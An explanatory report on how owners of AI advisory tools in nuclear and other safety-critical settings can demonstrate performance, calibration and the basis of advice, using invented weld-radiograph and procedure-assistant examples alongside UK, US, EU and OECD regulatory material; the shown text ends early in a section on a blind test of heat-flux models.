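# Evidence that an AI advisory tool performs correctly and reports its own uncertainty in safety-relevant settings

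## Advisory tools and the ways they can cause harm

An advisory tool is an AI system that gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision and the action to that person. Examples include software that marks suspicious spots on a radiograph for an inspector, a system that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, and a chatbot that tells a control-room operator which procedure applies. Because people act on the tool's output, a wrong output can lead to an accident. Where errors can cause harm, regulators expect the tool's owner to produce evidence, before use, that the tool performs correctly.

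### Information, advice and action

AI systems are usually classified by their autonomy, meaning how much they can do without a person. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, sets out four levels of autonomy.

| | Level | What the AI system does | What the person does |
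|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Information | Supplies information or insight | Interprets it and decides |
| No action | Advice | Gives advice or suggests an action | Reviews it and must actively accept it |
| Action | Limited control | Takes simple decisions and acts within set limits, for example on a single actuator | Oversees, and can intervene or veto |
| Action | Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions across several interdependent systems | Has little oversight |

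Advisory tools occupy the first two rows. The step from information to advice matters because it changes what the person can check. An operator who doubts a temperature on an AI-generated display can usually find the same temperature somewhere else. Adelard considers advice much harder to check, since it is difficult to know the range of advice a system might give and harder still to know the reasons for it. Within the information level, a system that only fetches the right document is fairly easy to justify, but one that summarises the document is harder to justify because it leaves things out.

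A tool can also change level while its software stays the same. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) gives the example of language models that search and sort a plant's reports of past events. Engineers use them offline, with time to think about the results. If someone connects the same system to the control room to advise operators during a disturbance, it enters what Bye calls the control loop, which consists of the functions, including human operators, that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. Evidence about a tool therefore always applies to an intended use, meaning a stated task with stated users, inputs and conditions.

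### Two invented examples

Two examples serve from here on. Both are fictitious, numbers included.

The weld tool reads radiographs of pipe welds for a nuclear plant. For each image, it gives the probability that the weld has a reportable defect, such as a pore or a lack of fusion. This is its stated probability, meaning the chance it assigns to its own answer. The tool receives 20,000 images a year, and 1 weld in 100 is defective, so there are 200 defective welds and 19,800 sound ones. An inspector examines and decides on every image.

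Real projects are close to this invented example. ONR (2025) named the interpretation of weld radiographs as a possible test case for its regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies explore together how to assure a new technology. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the resulting concept, from Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C. An AI component sorts the films, then a qualified radiographer reviews those with actionable defects and checks the cleared ones only periodically. The target is a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect at a 95% confidence level, which is also the current industry standard. This concept goes further than the invented tool. If no person looks at most of the cleared films, no person accepts the tool's advice on them, and that part of the work arguably counts as limited control under Adelard's definitions.

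The second example is the procedure assistant, a language model that answers operators' questions about plant procedures and cites the passages it uses. It gives information when an operator asks for the maximum temperature of a tank, and advice when an operator asks what to do after a pump has tripped.

### How an error gets past the person who decides

Having a person make the final decision protects against an advisory tool's errors only when that person can see them.

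Suppose an operator asks the procedure assistant for the conditions for restarting a pump. The procedure lists four, but the assistant gives only three, each correct and correctly cited. The operator can find the omission only by reading through the procedure, which the assistant is meant to make unnecessary. Adelard names plainly incorrect information, omission and bias as ways an information system can fail, and considers the last two substantially harder to identify. A biased weld tool might give probabilities that are too low for one kind of weld. No single probability would look odd, and the pattern would emerge only over hundreds of images, which an inspector sees one at a time.

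Language models produce text by continuing a passage in a statistically likely way, so a false answer is as fluent and well organised as a true one. Adelard calls such answers "plausible yet wrong" and holds that developers cannot in general eliminate them, so the wider system has to catch them.

Operators draw on many sources besides the tool, and Adelard expects these to expose a wrong output if the operator has the time, experience and knowledge to notice it. But companies may buy the tool to increase throughput or to employ less skilled, cheaper staff, which weakens the safeguard that the tool's safety argument depends on. Bye asks whether human oversight is possible without human insight, and notes that users can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that gives right ones. Even competent people are known to over-rely on tools by accepting wrong advice, and a person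 may be blamed for an error they had no means of detecting.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion study for ONR, grades the risk of deployment in two ways. The first is by autonomy, with risk graded low for systems that provide information or advice, medium for limited control, and high for full autonomy. Adelard cautions that these grades are relative, and that an informative or advisory system could still pose a high risk if it could mislead operators in decisions about critical plant operations.

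The second grading combines the impact of a failure with the chance of anyone noticing it.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact on safety functions | Significant impact on safety functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

A failure counts as detectable if conventional monitors catch it easily or if it is obvious to a human overseer, at the time or soon after. It counts as undetectable if finding it takes in-depth analysis, or if the output is wrong but so plausible that nobody can tell it from a correct one. Such a failure will probably go unnoticed for some time, until it begins to impair other functions or plant systems.

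Adelard deliberately left the frequency of failures out of this table because it is hard to determine for AI. For instance, developers cannot easily predict how often a model will receive an input unlike anything in its training data. The table can therefore be used to decide how much evidence a tool needs, but not to estimate how often the tool will fail.

For both invented tools, the result depends heavily on how the tool is used. Adelard lists a chat-style language model that assists operators as an example of a system with minimal safety risk, provided the owner can soundly argue that its failures are independent of the plant's safe operation. That argument is easy to make when operators ask about canteen hours, but not when they ask about the restart conditions of a pump that cools the reactor. In that case, the missing fourth condition belongs in the bottom right cell. The weld tool's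 row depends on working practice. A defect that the tool overlooks is detectable while the inspector reads every film with full attention, but it may stay hidden until the pipe leaks if the inspector starts merely glancing at films the tool gives low probabilities.

Errors on the cautious side can also cause harm. Adelard points out that a high rate of false positives can put stress on operators and raise the risk even where the AI system has no safety function. It adds that operators may come to ignore such a system altogether, even when an alarm is genuine.

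### Why a learned model needs different evidence

Engineers who write conventional safety software start from a specification of what the program must do for every input. For example, if a function must stop a pump when the pressure exceeds a limit, reviewers can trace that requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. A tester can try pressures just below and just above the limit and infer how the function behaves at other pressures, because its behaviour is predictable. When engineers find a fault, they correct it and show that the rest of the program still works.

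None of this applies to the weld tool. Nobody can write down, in terms of grey pixels, what a lack of fusion looks like in every possible image. If that were possible, developers would probably write a conventional program. Instead, they collect images that experts have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs largely match the labels. Adelard describes the training data as, in effect, the specification. Because training sets the weights, there is no design decision to trace. Correct outputs on two similar images do not guarantee a correct output on a third that lies between them. Retraining the model to fix one error changes its behaviour on all inputs and is likely to introduce new errors.

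The model may also learn something other than what its developers intended. In a medical example from Adelard, a model meant to detect anomalies in radiograms could instead learn to detect the name of the submitting hospital, if most of the positive examples came from there. A weld tool could similarly learn to detect the markers that a particular workshop puts on its films.

The inputs that lead to failure cannot be worked out in advance, so Adelard regards it as more practical to treat the failures as random. Much of the evidence for these tools is therefore statistical, based on counting errors in a sample of cases. Adelard also judges that an AI component cannot feasibly reach the reliability of conventional software at present, so most of the safety argument has to rest on the surrounding system, including the person who decides.

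The weld tool is easier to assess than the procedure assistant. It does one task, does not learn after training, and always gives the same output for the same image. ONR found such narrow machine learning less onerous to validate than generative AI, partly because a person can look at the radiograph and judge the result. The procedure assistant accepts any question an operator can type. Bye remarks that 94% correct answers may be good in some applications, but that nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

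### Misses, false alarms, discrimination and calibration

A tester scores a tool by comparing its output with a reference answer, which the tester treats as correct. Suppose the weld tool flags every image to which it gives a probability of 10% or more, and that over a year it flags 180 of the 200 defective welds and 594 of the 19,800 sound ones.

A *miss* is a failure to report something that is present. The tool misses 20 defective welds, or 10% of them. A *false alarm* is a report of something that is absent. The tool raises 594 false alarms, on 3% of the sound welds. Sound welds outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, so even a 3% false alarm rate means that only 180 of the 774 flags (23%) point to a real defect.

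Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5%, for example, would reduce the misses or leave them unchanged, but it would also cause more false alarms. ONR calls the chosen balance the operating point. A single accuracy figure does not show this balance. A tool that classified every weld as sound would be right 99% of the time and would miss all 200 defects. For the procedure assistant, an omitted condition is a miss and an invented one is a false alarm.

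*Discrimination* is the ability to rank cases correctly. For a tool that inspects welds, it can be measured by how often a randomly chosen defective weld is given a higher probability of being defective than a randomly chosen sound one. Discrimination is perfect if this always happens, and no better than a coin toss if it happens half the time.

A tool is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 images that the tool gives a 20% probability of being defective, about 20 should turn out to be defective.

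A tool can rank images well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated weld tool leaves the ranking unchanged, but 20 in 100 of the images marked "10%" are then defective. Since 1 weld in 100 is defective, a tool that gives every image a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it can't distinguish defective welds from sound ones.

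### Three things to demonstrate

The owner of an advisory tool has to demonstrate its performance, its uncertainty and the basis of its advice. Demonstrating performance means showing that misses and false alarms stay within the claimed limits across the operating envelope (the range of inputs and conditions the claim covers). Demonstrating uncertainty means showing that the tool's stated probabilities match its actual errors. The basis of the advice is whatever determined the output, and the owner has to present it in a form that someone can check.

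Good performance figures don't show whether a tool reports its uncertainty correctly. If the tool gave the 20 images with missed defects probabilities of 8% or 9%, just under the threshold, an inspector who sees the figure has a reason to look again, whereas a figure of 0.1% gives the inspector a reason to move on. A tool that reports 0.1% is therefore far more dangerous, even though it misses the same number of defects. The owner also cannot simply trust the model's own number. Adelard regards a model's "confidence value" as an approximation at best, one that nobody should read as a probability or use in reliability calculations.

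A tool's performance and calibration can both look excellent in testing even when its output depends on the wrong features. For example, a weld inspection tool that has learned to recognise a workshop's film markers will score well as long as the test films come from the same workshops as the training films. It will fail when a new supplier starts work. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases met in use and those used for training or testing. Examining which parts of the image the output depends on might reveal the problem in advance, but testing more films from the old workshops would not.

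Showing the basis for an answer does not establish how often the tool is wrong. The procedure assistant may cite real passages and report them accurately, but still pick the wrong passage at an unknown rate. Adelard adds that an explanation is appropriate only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and does not think current "explainable" AI methods meet this condition. Citations are easier to check because the operator can compare them with the procedure. However, they cover only what the answer contains, so there is no citation for the fourth restart condition, which the answer left out.

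## What regulators ask for and how it becomes testable claims

Regulators rarely tell the owner of an advisory tool what error rate to reach. They state goals, such as keeping risk low or letting a doctor review the reasons for a recommendation, and the owner has to turn these into figures and defend them. The legal force of a goal depends on the document it appears in. Statutes are binding, guidance describes ways of satisfying the law, drafts are open for comment, and research findings are not binding even when a regulator publishes them.

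### Nuclear power

Whatever technology a UK nuclear operator uses, its main duty is to show that it has reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adopting each further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. ONR describes UK law as largely goal-setting, meaning that it sets what operators must achieve but not how. Operators can normally use established good practice to work out how, but good practice for AI is still emerging.

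For conventional computer-based systems, UK operators present evidence that the developers followed good practice at every stage, along with an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard expects AI systems to need both, but considers both weaker than for conventional systems. AI development changes too quickly for good practice to settle, and assessors can often do little with a trained model except feed it inputs and look at the outputs.

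*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out principles shared by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). It has no legal force and, according to its disclaimer, should not be read as requirements or guidance. If one regulator accepts an AI system, the others may still want to assess it themselves.

One of its examples, an AI system that helps control-room operators make decisions, closely resembles the procedure assistant. No standard deals with such a system. The regulators would expect the plant's owner to gather the closest standards, such as those on control rooms and software safety, identify where they do not fit, and manage the risk in those gaps by other means. Where a person can verify an output before acting on it, but an unnoticed error could seriously affect safety, CNSC, UK ONR and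 US NRC call for a robust process for verifying any outputs. They add that the system may need to display its uncertainty and raise an alarm when its performance is questionable.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs RegLab, an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and technology developers work through a hypothetical case together. The first cycle dealt with an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. According to *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants found explainable AI essential to a safety justification but insufficient on its own where the safety implications are high. For example, an explanation of one flagged film doesn't show how many defects the weld tool misses in a year. Participants wanted quantifiable, auditable justifications, with other protective measures kept in place.

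RegLab's participants also wanted assurance of the data, since a large dataset is not necessarily representative. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they suggested independent verification of the data, records that let an auditor trace it, and tight boundaries that stop the system from operating beyond the conditions it was trained on. They also recommended that a group write technical guidance on subjects including uncertainty standards and validation protocols. Until that guidance exists, each owner has to propose its own standards and protocols.

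ONR reached a similar view in its 2025–26 sandbox, though the sandbox report is explicitly not a formal regulatory position. ONR expects that, in the near term, each application will probably need its own evidence framework, proportionate to the AI's role and the risk. Users should have clear information about the system's limitations, and seeing its level of uncertainty helps them trust it to the right degree. An owner who moves a tool to a new application has to reassess the case for it, even if the task looks the same.

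### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that advises doctors as a medical device only if it meets the legal definition of one. Congress excluded software from that definition if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals; it must display or analyse medical information; it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment; and it must enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. These criteria are binding law. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance that it revised in January 2026.

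Of these rules, the fourth criterion comes closest to defining a checkable basis for advice. The FDA looks for a plain-language explanation of how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on, and what patient information the recommendation used. It considers software for urgent decisions to fail the criterion because the professional has no time to review the basis for the advice. By that reasoning, the procedure assistant could pass when engineers use it to plan maintenance but fail during a reactor disturbance, even if it showed the same citations.

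But the criterion is part of an exemption from device regulation. Software that meets all four criteria is exempt even if nobody has measured its errors. Software that reads X-rays, the medical counterpart of the weld tool, can never qualify because it analyses images, so its maker must satisfy the device rules however well the software explains its results.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published as draft guidance in January 2025, covers AI software that does count as a device. It recommends that makers test on data kept separate from the development data and drawn from the population the device is meant for. It also recommends reporting results with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant subgroups of patients. These intervals describe how uncertain the test results are, not how accurate the device's stated probabilities are for individual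 patients. A large test can produce narrow intervals even when those probabilities are badly wrong.

Under US device law, makers of many devices gain clearance by showing that theirs is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. This means showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one, so the old device's performance becomes the standard.

### Aviation and the EU AI Act

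The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, published in November 2025, and took comments until February 2026. The notice is not legally binding. EASA planned to apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation through a further proposal.

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 and 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) places AI that assists people at the lowest of three levels and AI that works in a team with people at the next. Its central idea is learning assurance, which serves the same purpose for trained models as the step-by-step checks that aviation engineers apply to conventional software. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model reaches a specified level of performance and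 will maintain it on data it has not seen. They also have to define the operating conditions, which limit the range of unseen data the model must handle.

The EU AI Act is binding law, and three of its articles on high-risk systems roughly match what an advisory tool's owner has to demonstrate. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that state its accuracy and the circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, but does not define "appropriate".

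These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, including safety components in electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The three articles do not apply directly to aircraft systems, but EU lawmakers must take them into account when writing aviation rules, which is one reason for EASA's proposal. The Act does not bind plants in the UK.

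| Document | Standing | Main expectation |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear safety law | Binding | Risks as low as reasonably practicable |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Binding, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Interpretable output, effective oversight, declared accuracy |
| FDA, decision support | Non-binding guidance on a binding exemption | The professional can review the basis independently |
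| FDA, AI-enabled devices | Draft of January 2025 | Validation on separate, representative data |
| EASA | Proposal of November 2025 | Assurance of the learning process within defined conditions |
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | Shared principles | Existing standards first, with independent layers of protection |
| OECD NEA and ONR | Findings from exercises | Auditable justification and evidence specific to the application |

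None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for advisory tools in general. The figures in ONR's report, such as the 90% detection target for welds, are targets for individual projects.

### From an expectation to a claim

Adelard observes that many organisations have published principles for AI but have said very little about how to apply them to a real system. It recommends turning each principle into claims, meaning statements that evidence can support or refute, and splitting these into smaller claims until it is clear what evidence would support each one. "The tool is accurate" does not qualify as a claim because no test result could contradict it.

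For the weld tool, the first step is to write down the intended use. Suppose the owner writes that the tool advises a qualified inspector who examines every film, that the films show steel pipe welds between 10 and 40 mm thick, and that they come from three named workshops. Each detail limits what the evidence has to cover. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a weld inspection model moved from one type of metal to another, where its usefulness depends heavily on its training and test data. The written description also makes clear that films from a fourth workshop are outside the claim.

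The next step is to identify the hazard, meaning how a wrong output could lead to harm. For the weld tool, it is a defect that everyone misses and that later lets radioactive material leak. The hazard is less direct in another example from the three regulators, where an AI system studies a plant's turbine maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can trip the reactor, so the reactor's protection systems have to act more often than they should. An owner who considered only the turbine would have classed the tool as harmless.

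The hazard determines how much error is tolerable. Suppose that the plant's safety analysis allows at most 7 defective welds a year to get past radiography, because later pressure tests and leak monitoring can deal with that number. A defective weld can get past in two ways: the tool misses it and so does the inspector, or the tool flags it and the inspector wrongly dismisses the flag. Let *m* be the share of defective welds that the tool misses, *u* the share of those that the inspector also misses, and *d* the share of correct flags that the inspector dismisses. With 200 defective welds a year, the expected number that get past is

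200 × [*m* × *u* + (1 − *m*) × *d*].

If the tool misses 5%, the inspector misses half of those, and the inspector dismisses 1% of correct flags, the result is 200 × (0.025 + 0.0095) = 6.9, just within the limit. If the tool misses 10%, as it did at the earlier threshold, the result is 11.8. The weld tool's claim therefore specifies 5%, and to meet it the owner has to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

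The result also depends heavily on the inspector. If inspectors miss 10% of all defects when they work alone, *u* is probably higher than 10%, because a faint defect that the tool misses is probably hard for a person to see too, and the inspector may look less closely after reading a low probability. The owner has assumed 50%, which needs its own evidence. If inspectors began to only glance at films with a low probability and missed 90% of these defects, 10.9 defective welds would get past inspection each year, even though the tool still met its claim.

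A comparator is whatever the tool replaces or competes with. ONR expects risk assessments to compare AI with the alternatives, though it notes that real-world data for this is often scarce. Here the comparator is the inspector alone, who misses 20 defective welds a year. At a 10% miss rate, the tool and inspector together would let 11.8 through, which is better than the inspector alone but still above the tolerable limit. The owner needs both tests because a tool can improve on current practice and still leave an unacceptable risk, or meet the limit when a simpler method would do better.

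Sometimes the comparator is very demanding. One use in ONR's sandbox was an AI system that picks out specific items from nuclear waste, which operators now do by eye. The present process combines careful inspection with gamma checks and sends no items to the wrong category. The companies want to work faster while keeping it that way. The AI currently detects about 80% of these items. A separate gamma detector would verify the items the AI identifies, but on that description it would catch only false identifications, because items the AI misses would never reach it.

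The last step is to set the pass criterion. The owner fixes it before testing, along with the test films and the flagging threshold, because otherwise they may be tempted to try again after a failed test. Suppose the tool's true miss rate is just above the limit, and it has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. An owner who runs five independent tests and reports only the best has a 23% chance of reporting a pass (1 − 0.95⁵). Trying several thresholds on the same films, or dropping awkward films after seeing the results, also raises the chance of a false pass, by an amount that is hard to calculate.

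### Three claims for the weld tool

The performance claim is that, within its intended use, the tool misses at most 5% of reportable defects, shown at a 95% confidence level. This confidence level means that a tool with a true miss rate above 5% would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. A tool that misses exactly 5% of the defects in the test therefore fails, because its true miss rate could easily be higher. The number of test films determines how far below 5% the tool's miss rate in the test must be.

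The claim is stricter than the current industry standard of 90% detection. It also needs two additions. The owner sets a limit on false alarms, for example 6% of sound welds, or 1,188 a year, because a tool could avoid all misses by flagging every film. ONR's account of the real weld project shows why the limit has to be set early. The companies train and test their models on images of each defect type, with no images of normal welds in either set. Such a test can measure misses but not how often the tool would flag a sound weld.

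The owner should also set a separate limit on the miss rate for each type of defect whose consequences are serious. Suppose 1 defect in 10 is a lack of fusion, and the tool misses 40% of these but only 1% of all others. Its overall miss rate is 4.9%, so it could pass a large enough test while missing 40% of what may be the most dangerous defects.

For calibration, the owner might group films by stated probability and claim that, in every group averaging below 20%, the true share of defective welds is between half and twice the average stated probability. In a group averaging 2%, between 1% and 4% of the welds would have to be defective. A fixed margin such as five percentage points would be too loose for these groups, because it would allow 5% of the welds to be defective in a group averaging 0.1%, where an inspector is most inclined to pass films quickly. Groups averaging 20% or more could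 have a fixed margin. The claim also has to state that it applies to the usual mix of 1 defective weld in 100, because the observed shares would be much higher in a test set where half the welds were defective.

To make the basis of advice testable, suppose the tool outlines the part of the film that led it to raise a flag. The owner claims that replacing the outlined part with an image of sound weld brings the stated probability below the threshold in at least 95% of flagged films. If the tool had learned to recognise a workshop's markers instead of defects, the probability would stay high and the claim would fail. The claim covers only flagged films, because a film with a missed defect has no outlined part to replace.

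### How a safety case joins the claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Nuclear operators often arrange it as claims, argument and evidence. The claim states what is true of the system, the evidence is a document such as a test report, and the argument explains why this evidence is enough to accept the claim. For example, a 4% miss rate on 1,000 defective welds supports the claim about the weld tool only if those welds resemble the ones in use and the reference answers are right, so the argument has to show both. Inexperienced writers tend to leave out the argument because a good test result seems sufficient without it.

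In its sandbox, ONR used a mock case with three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and the system will meet them in the future. For the weld tool, the limit of 7 defective welds is one of the requirements. The formula is the argument that connects this limit to three smaller claims, about the tool's misses (*m*), the inspector's misses (*u*) and the dismissed flags (*d*). Tests of the tool alone can support only the claim about *m*. Claims about the future need evidence from monitoring and change control.

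The University of York's AMLAS method, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, gives developers a way to build the part of the case that concerns the trained model. Hawkins, Paterson, Picardi and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages, each with a template argument that developers complete with their own evidence. Applied to the weld tool, the stages are:

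1. Scoping: the developers record what the wider system needs from the model and in which conditions, here a miss rate of at most 5% on films from the three workshops.
2. Safety requirements: they restate this need in terms that a model can satisfy, such as a limit for each defect type and for films of different darkness.
3. Data: they specify which films they need, and justify that the films they have are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
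4. Learning: they explain their choice of model and training method, and test the result on data reserved for this purpose.
5. Verification: they check the finished model against each safety requirement, using films that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment: they install the model in the real system and check that it still meets its requirements there, for instance with the plant's own scanner.

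The order of the stages matters because a weakness in one undermines those after it. If the requirement left out a defect type, a flawless verification test can still prove little. AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given, so if the owner wrongly assumed that inspectors find half the defects the tool misses, even a perfect AMLAS argument for the model will not reveal the mistake.

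A plant operator that buys a tool may not have access to the evidence these stages require. ONR warns that suppliers may object on intellectual property grounds when asked for evidence, and that the operator remains legally accountable even if they do. The operator should therefore secure access to the evidence before signing the contract.

Another danger is that people who write a safety case want it to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, address this by making doubts part of the case. They use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim might be false or an argument might not hold. The people writing the case should actively search for defeaters and record each one with its resolution, so that reviewers can judge whether the search was serious.

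For the weld tool, one defeater might be that the radiographers who labelled the training films also supplied the reference answers for the test. If they regularly miss a certain kind of pore, the tool has learned to miss it too, and the test marks the tool's answer as correct. The owner could resolve this by cutting open a sample of the welds. Another defeater might be that a workshop plans to replace its X-ray source. The owner could test films from the new source or narrow the claim to exclude them.

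Bloomfield and Rushby ask that the people making an argument be confident, once it is finished, that no realistic new information would overturn it. They accept that some doubts will remain, and ask that someone judge the risk from each, decide consciously whether to accept it, and record the decision. They also ask whether the evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. If the test films showed only large, obvious defects, a poor tool would pass as easily as a good one, so a pass would be almost no evidence that the tool works well.

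### Where confidence can rest

Experts disagree about how much of a safety case the AI component can support. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build sufficient confidence in the component itself. Testers cannot try every possible radiograph, or safely infer from the ones they tried how the model will handle the rest. The three regulators took almost as strong a position in 2024, holding that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of most AI systems and that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail.

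Adelard therefore wants owners to justify the whole system, and offers three alternative claims for doing so.

One possible claim is that the system tolerates the AI's failures because even a wrong output causes no hazard. The owner must know the full range of possible outputs and show that the system stays safe with all of them. The weld tool could come close to meeting this claim if inspectors recorded their own findings before seeing its output and used the tool only to add films for a second look. A bad output would then mostly waste time. But Adelard points out that a random number generator could also satisfy this kind of claim, so the owner still has to show that the AI is worth having.

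Another is that the AI could cause a hazard but other parts of the system prevent it. These may be people or automatic monitors that check the inputs, the model's internal state or the outputs. For example, a simple program could reject films that are too dark for the tool. For the procedure assistant, a conventional program could count the numbered restart conditions in the procedure and block any answer that lists fewer, which would catch the missing fourth condition. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because these usually depend on the same training data as the model.

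The remaining claim is that the AI could cause a hazard but prevents or reduces greater ones. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of AI that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. The AI might damage the cabinet, but this risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers avoid. The weld tool's owner could make this kind of claim by comparing 6.9 overlooked defects a year with 20, if good evidence supports both figures. Adelard expects most owners to combine these claims, using different ones for different hazards.

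The claim that other parts of the system prevent hazards draws on defence in depth, the nuclear industry's practice of placing several layers of protection between a fault and its consequences, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The protection depends on the layers failing independently. If the weld tool missed 5% of defects and the inspector independently missed 10%, only 0.5% would escape both, or 1 a year. If both missed the same faint defects, as many as 10 a year could escape. RegLab's participants suggested a more independent arrangement, in which fixed rules or physics models corroborate the AI's output, or the AI only supplements a conventional analysis.

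ONR's sandbox found no fundamental reason why its two narrow uses, weld inspection and waste characterisation, would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR qualified this finding, which reduces the apparent conflict with Adelard. It had limited information, and whether the uses can meet safety requirements will depend on their detailed design. In some of them, machine learning did not play a significant role, and other steps in the work partly mitigated its failures. ONR (2026) was more confident when it announced the findings in May 2026, stating that the project had shown that companies could safely pursue more kinds of AI use under the present rules. However, the sandbox examined only proposals and mock safety cases, so it could not show that any particular tool is safe.

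Much of the disagreement disappears once the required reliability is stated. Adelard's standard is the confidence that engineers can attain in conventional safety software, and tests of a trained model cannot come near it. A 5% miss rate is a far more modest claim, and an owner can test it with an achievable number of films. The weld tool's safety case can therefore rely partly on the component, as long as the inspector and later checks provide the rest of the assurance. The case for the procedure assistant is weaker, because operators can ask it anything and no list of test questions represents what they will ask. Its owner would do better to restrict the questions, check the answers with conventional software, or keep it away from decisions that affect safety.

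But Adelard's objection also applies in part to the modest claim. A miss rate measured in a test gives the probability of failure in use only if the plant's films continue to resemble the test films. The owner can support that assumption by choosing the test films well, but no pass criterion can guarantee it.

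## Choosing test cases and establishing the right answers

To test an advisory tool, the owner needs a set of cases and a reference answer for each one. Most mistakes in assembling them make the tool look better than it is. These mistakes are hard to catch because people are less likely to investigate a good score than a bad one.

### From the operating envelope to a sample

The owner first describes the population, meaning all the cases that the claim covers. For the weld tool, the written intended use already describes it. The owner then lists whatever might affect how hard a film is to read, such as the type and size of the defect, the darkness of the film and the X-ray source. The equivalent list in the FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers disease severity, patient characteristics, and the equipment and hospitals that produced the data. The FDA considers a single hospital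 generally insufficient and suggests that three or more in different parts of the US may be appropriate.

The simplest fair sample is every film from a given period. This gives the right mix of cases, but 2,000 consecutive films would include only about 20 defective welds. Owners can instead collect defective and sound welds separately, for example 1,000 defective and 2,000 sound. The miss rate and the false alarm rate remain valid because each depends on only one group, but any figure that combines the groups is distorted. If the tool misses 5% of defects and raises false alarms on 6% of sound welds, 89% of its flags are correct in this test (950 of 1,070), but only 14% are correct in a year of normal use (190 of 1,378).

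A test set can unintentionally end up with mostly easy cases. An archive of defective films contains the defects that inspectors found, while films with overlooked defects are filed as sound. People compiling a test set also tend to leave out blurred films and films with inconclusive reports. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defects are faint, and that the tool misses 30% of these but only 2% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 4.8%, but a test without the faint defects would show 2%. The owner should therefore write the rules for excluding films before anyone sees the tool's output, and keep a list of every excluded film with the reason. The FDA recommends that makers clean or process test data only in the ways that the finished device will process real data.

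The procedure assistant has no archive of questions before anyone uses it, but its owner could record what operators look up or ask each other during training sessions in the plant simulator. Questions that developers invent are probably tidier than real ones and more likely to have an answer in the procedures.

### Keeping test cases out of development

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test cases or their answers reaches the model during development. A common cause is having several images of the same object. Suppose there are four films of each weld, taken from different angles, and a developer assigns 80% of all films to training at random. For each test film, the chance that none of the other three films of that weld is in the training set is 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the test films therefore show a weld that also appears in the training set, and the model can score well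 by matching the weld's surface pattern to the label it learned in training. The developer can prevent this by assigning all the films of a weld to the same set.

A *shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the collected data but has no real connection to it, like the workshop markers the weld tool might learn to recognise. Splitting the data properly doesn't remove a shortcut, because the shortcut is present in both the development and test data. Testing on films from a source not used in development may expose it, which is one reason the FDA expects test data to generally come from different sites than the development data.

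Published test questions and their answers may also leak into a language model's training data, which includes enormous amounts of text from the web. An assistant could then answer a question about a standard reactor procedure from memory but fail on the plant's own version, which differs in one step. The owner can write new questions, keep them off the web, and avoid sending them to any service whose provider may use them for training. The owner can also change details of published questions, such as a pressure limit or the order of two steps, and compare the scores on the two versions. A clear drop on the altered questions suggests that the model had memorised the originals.

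The safest arrangement is for an independent party to hold the test cases and score the answers, so that the developers can't adjust the tool to the test, even unconsciously.

### A blind test of heat flux models

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised such a test for machine-learning models that predict critical heat flux, the rate of heating per unit of surface above which water suddenly becomes much less effective at cooling a reactor's fuel. Above this limit, the fuel rod may overheat and fail, so engineers need to predict it and stay below it. The best-known general method, a lookup table from 2006, has a root mean square error of nearly 39%.

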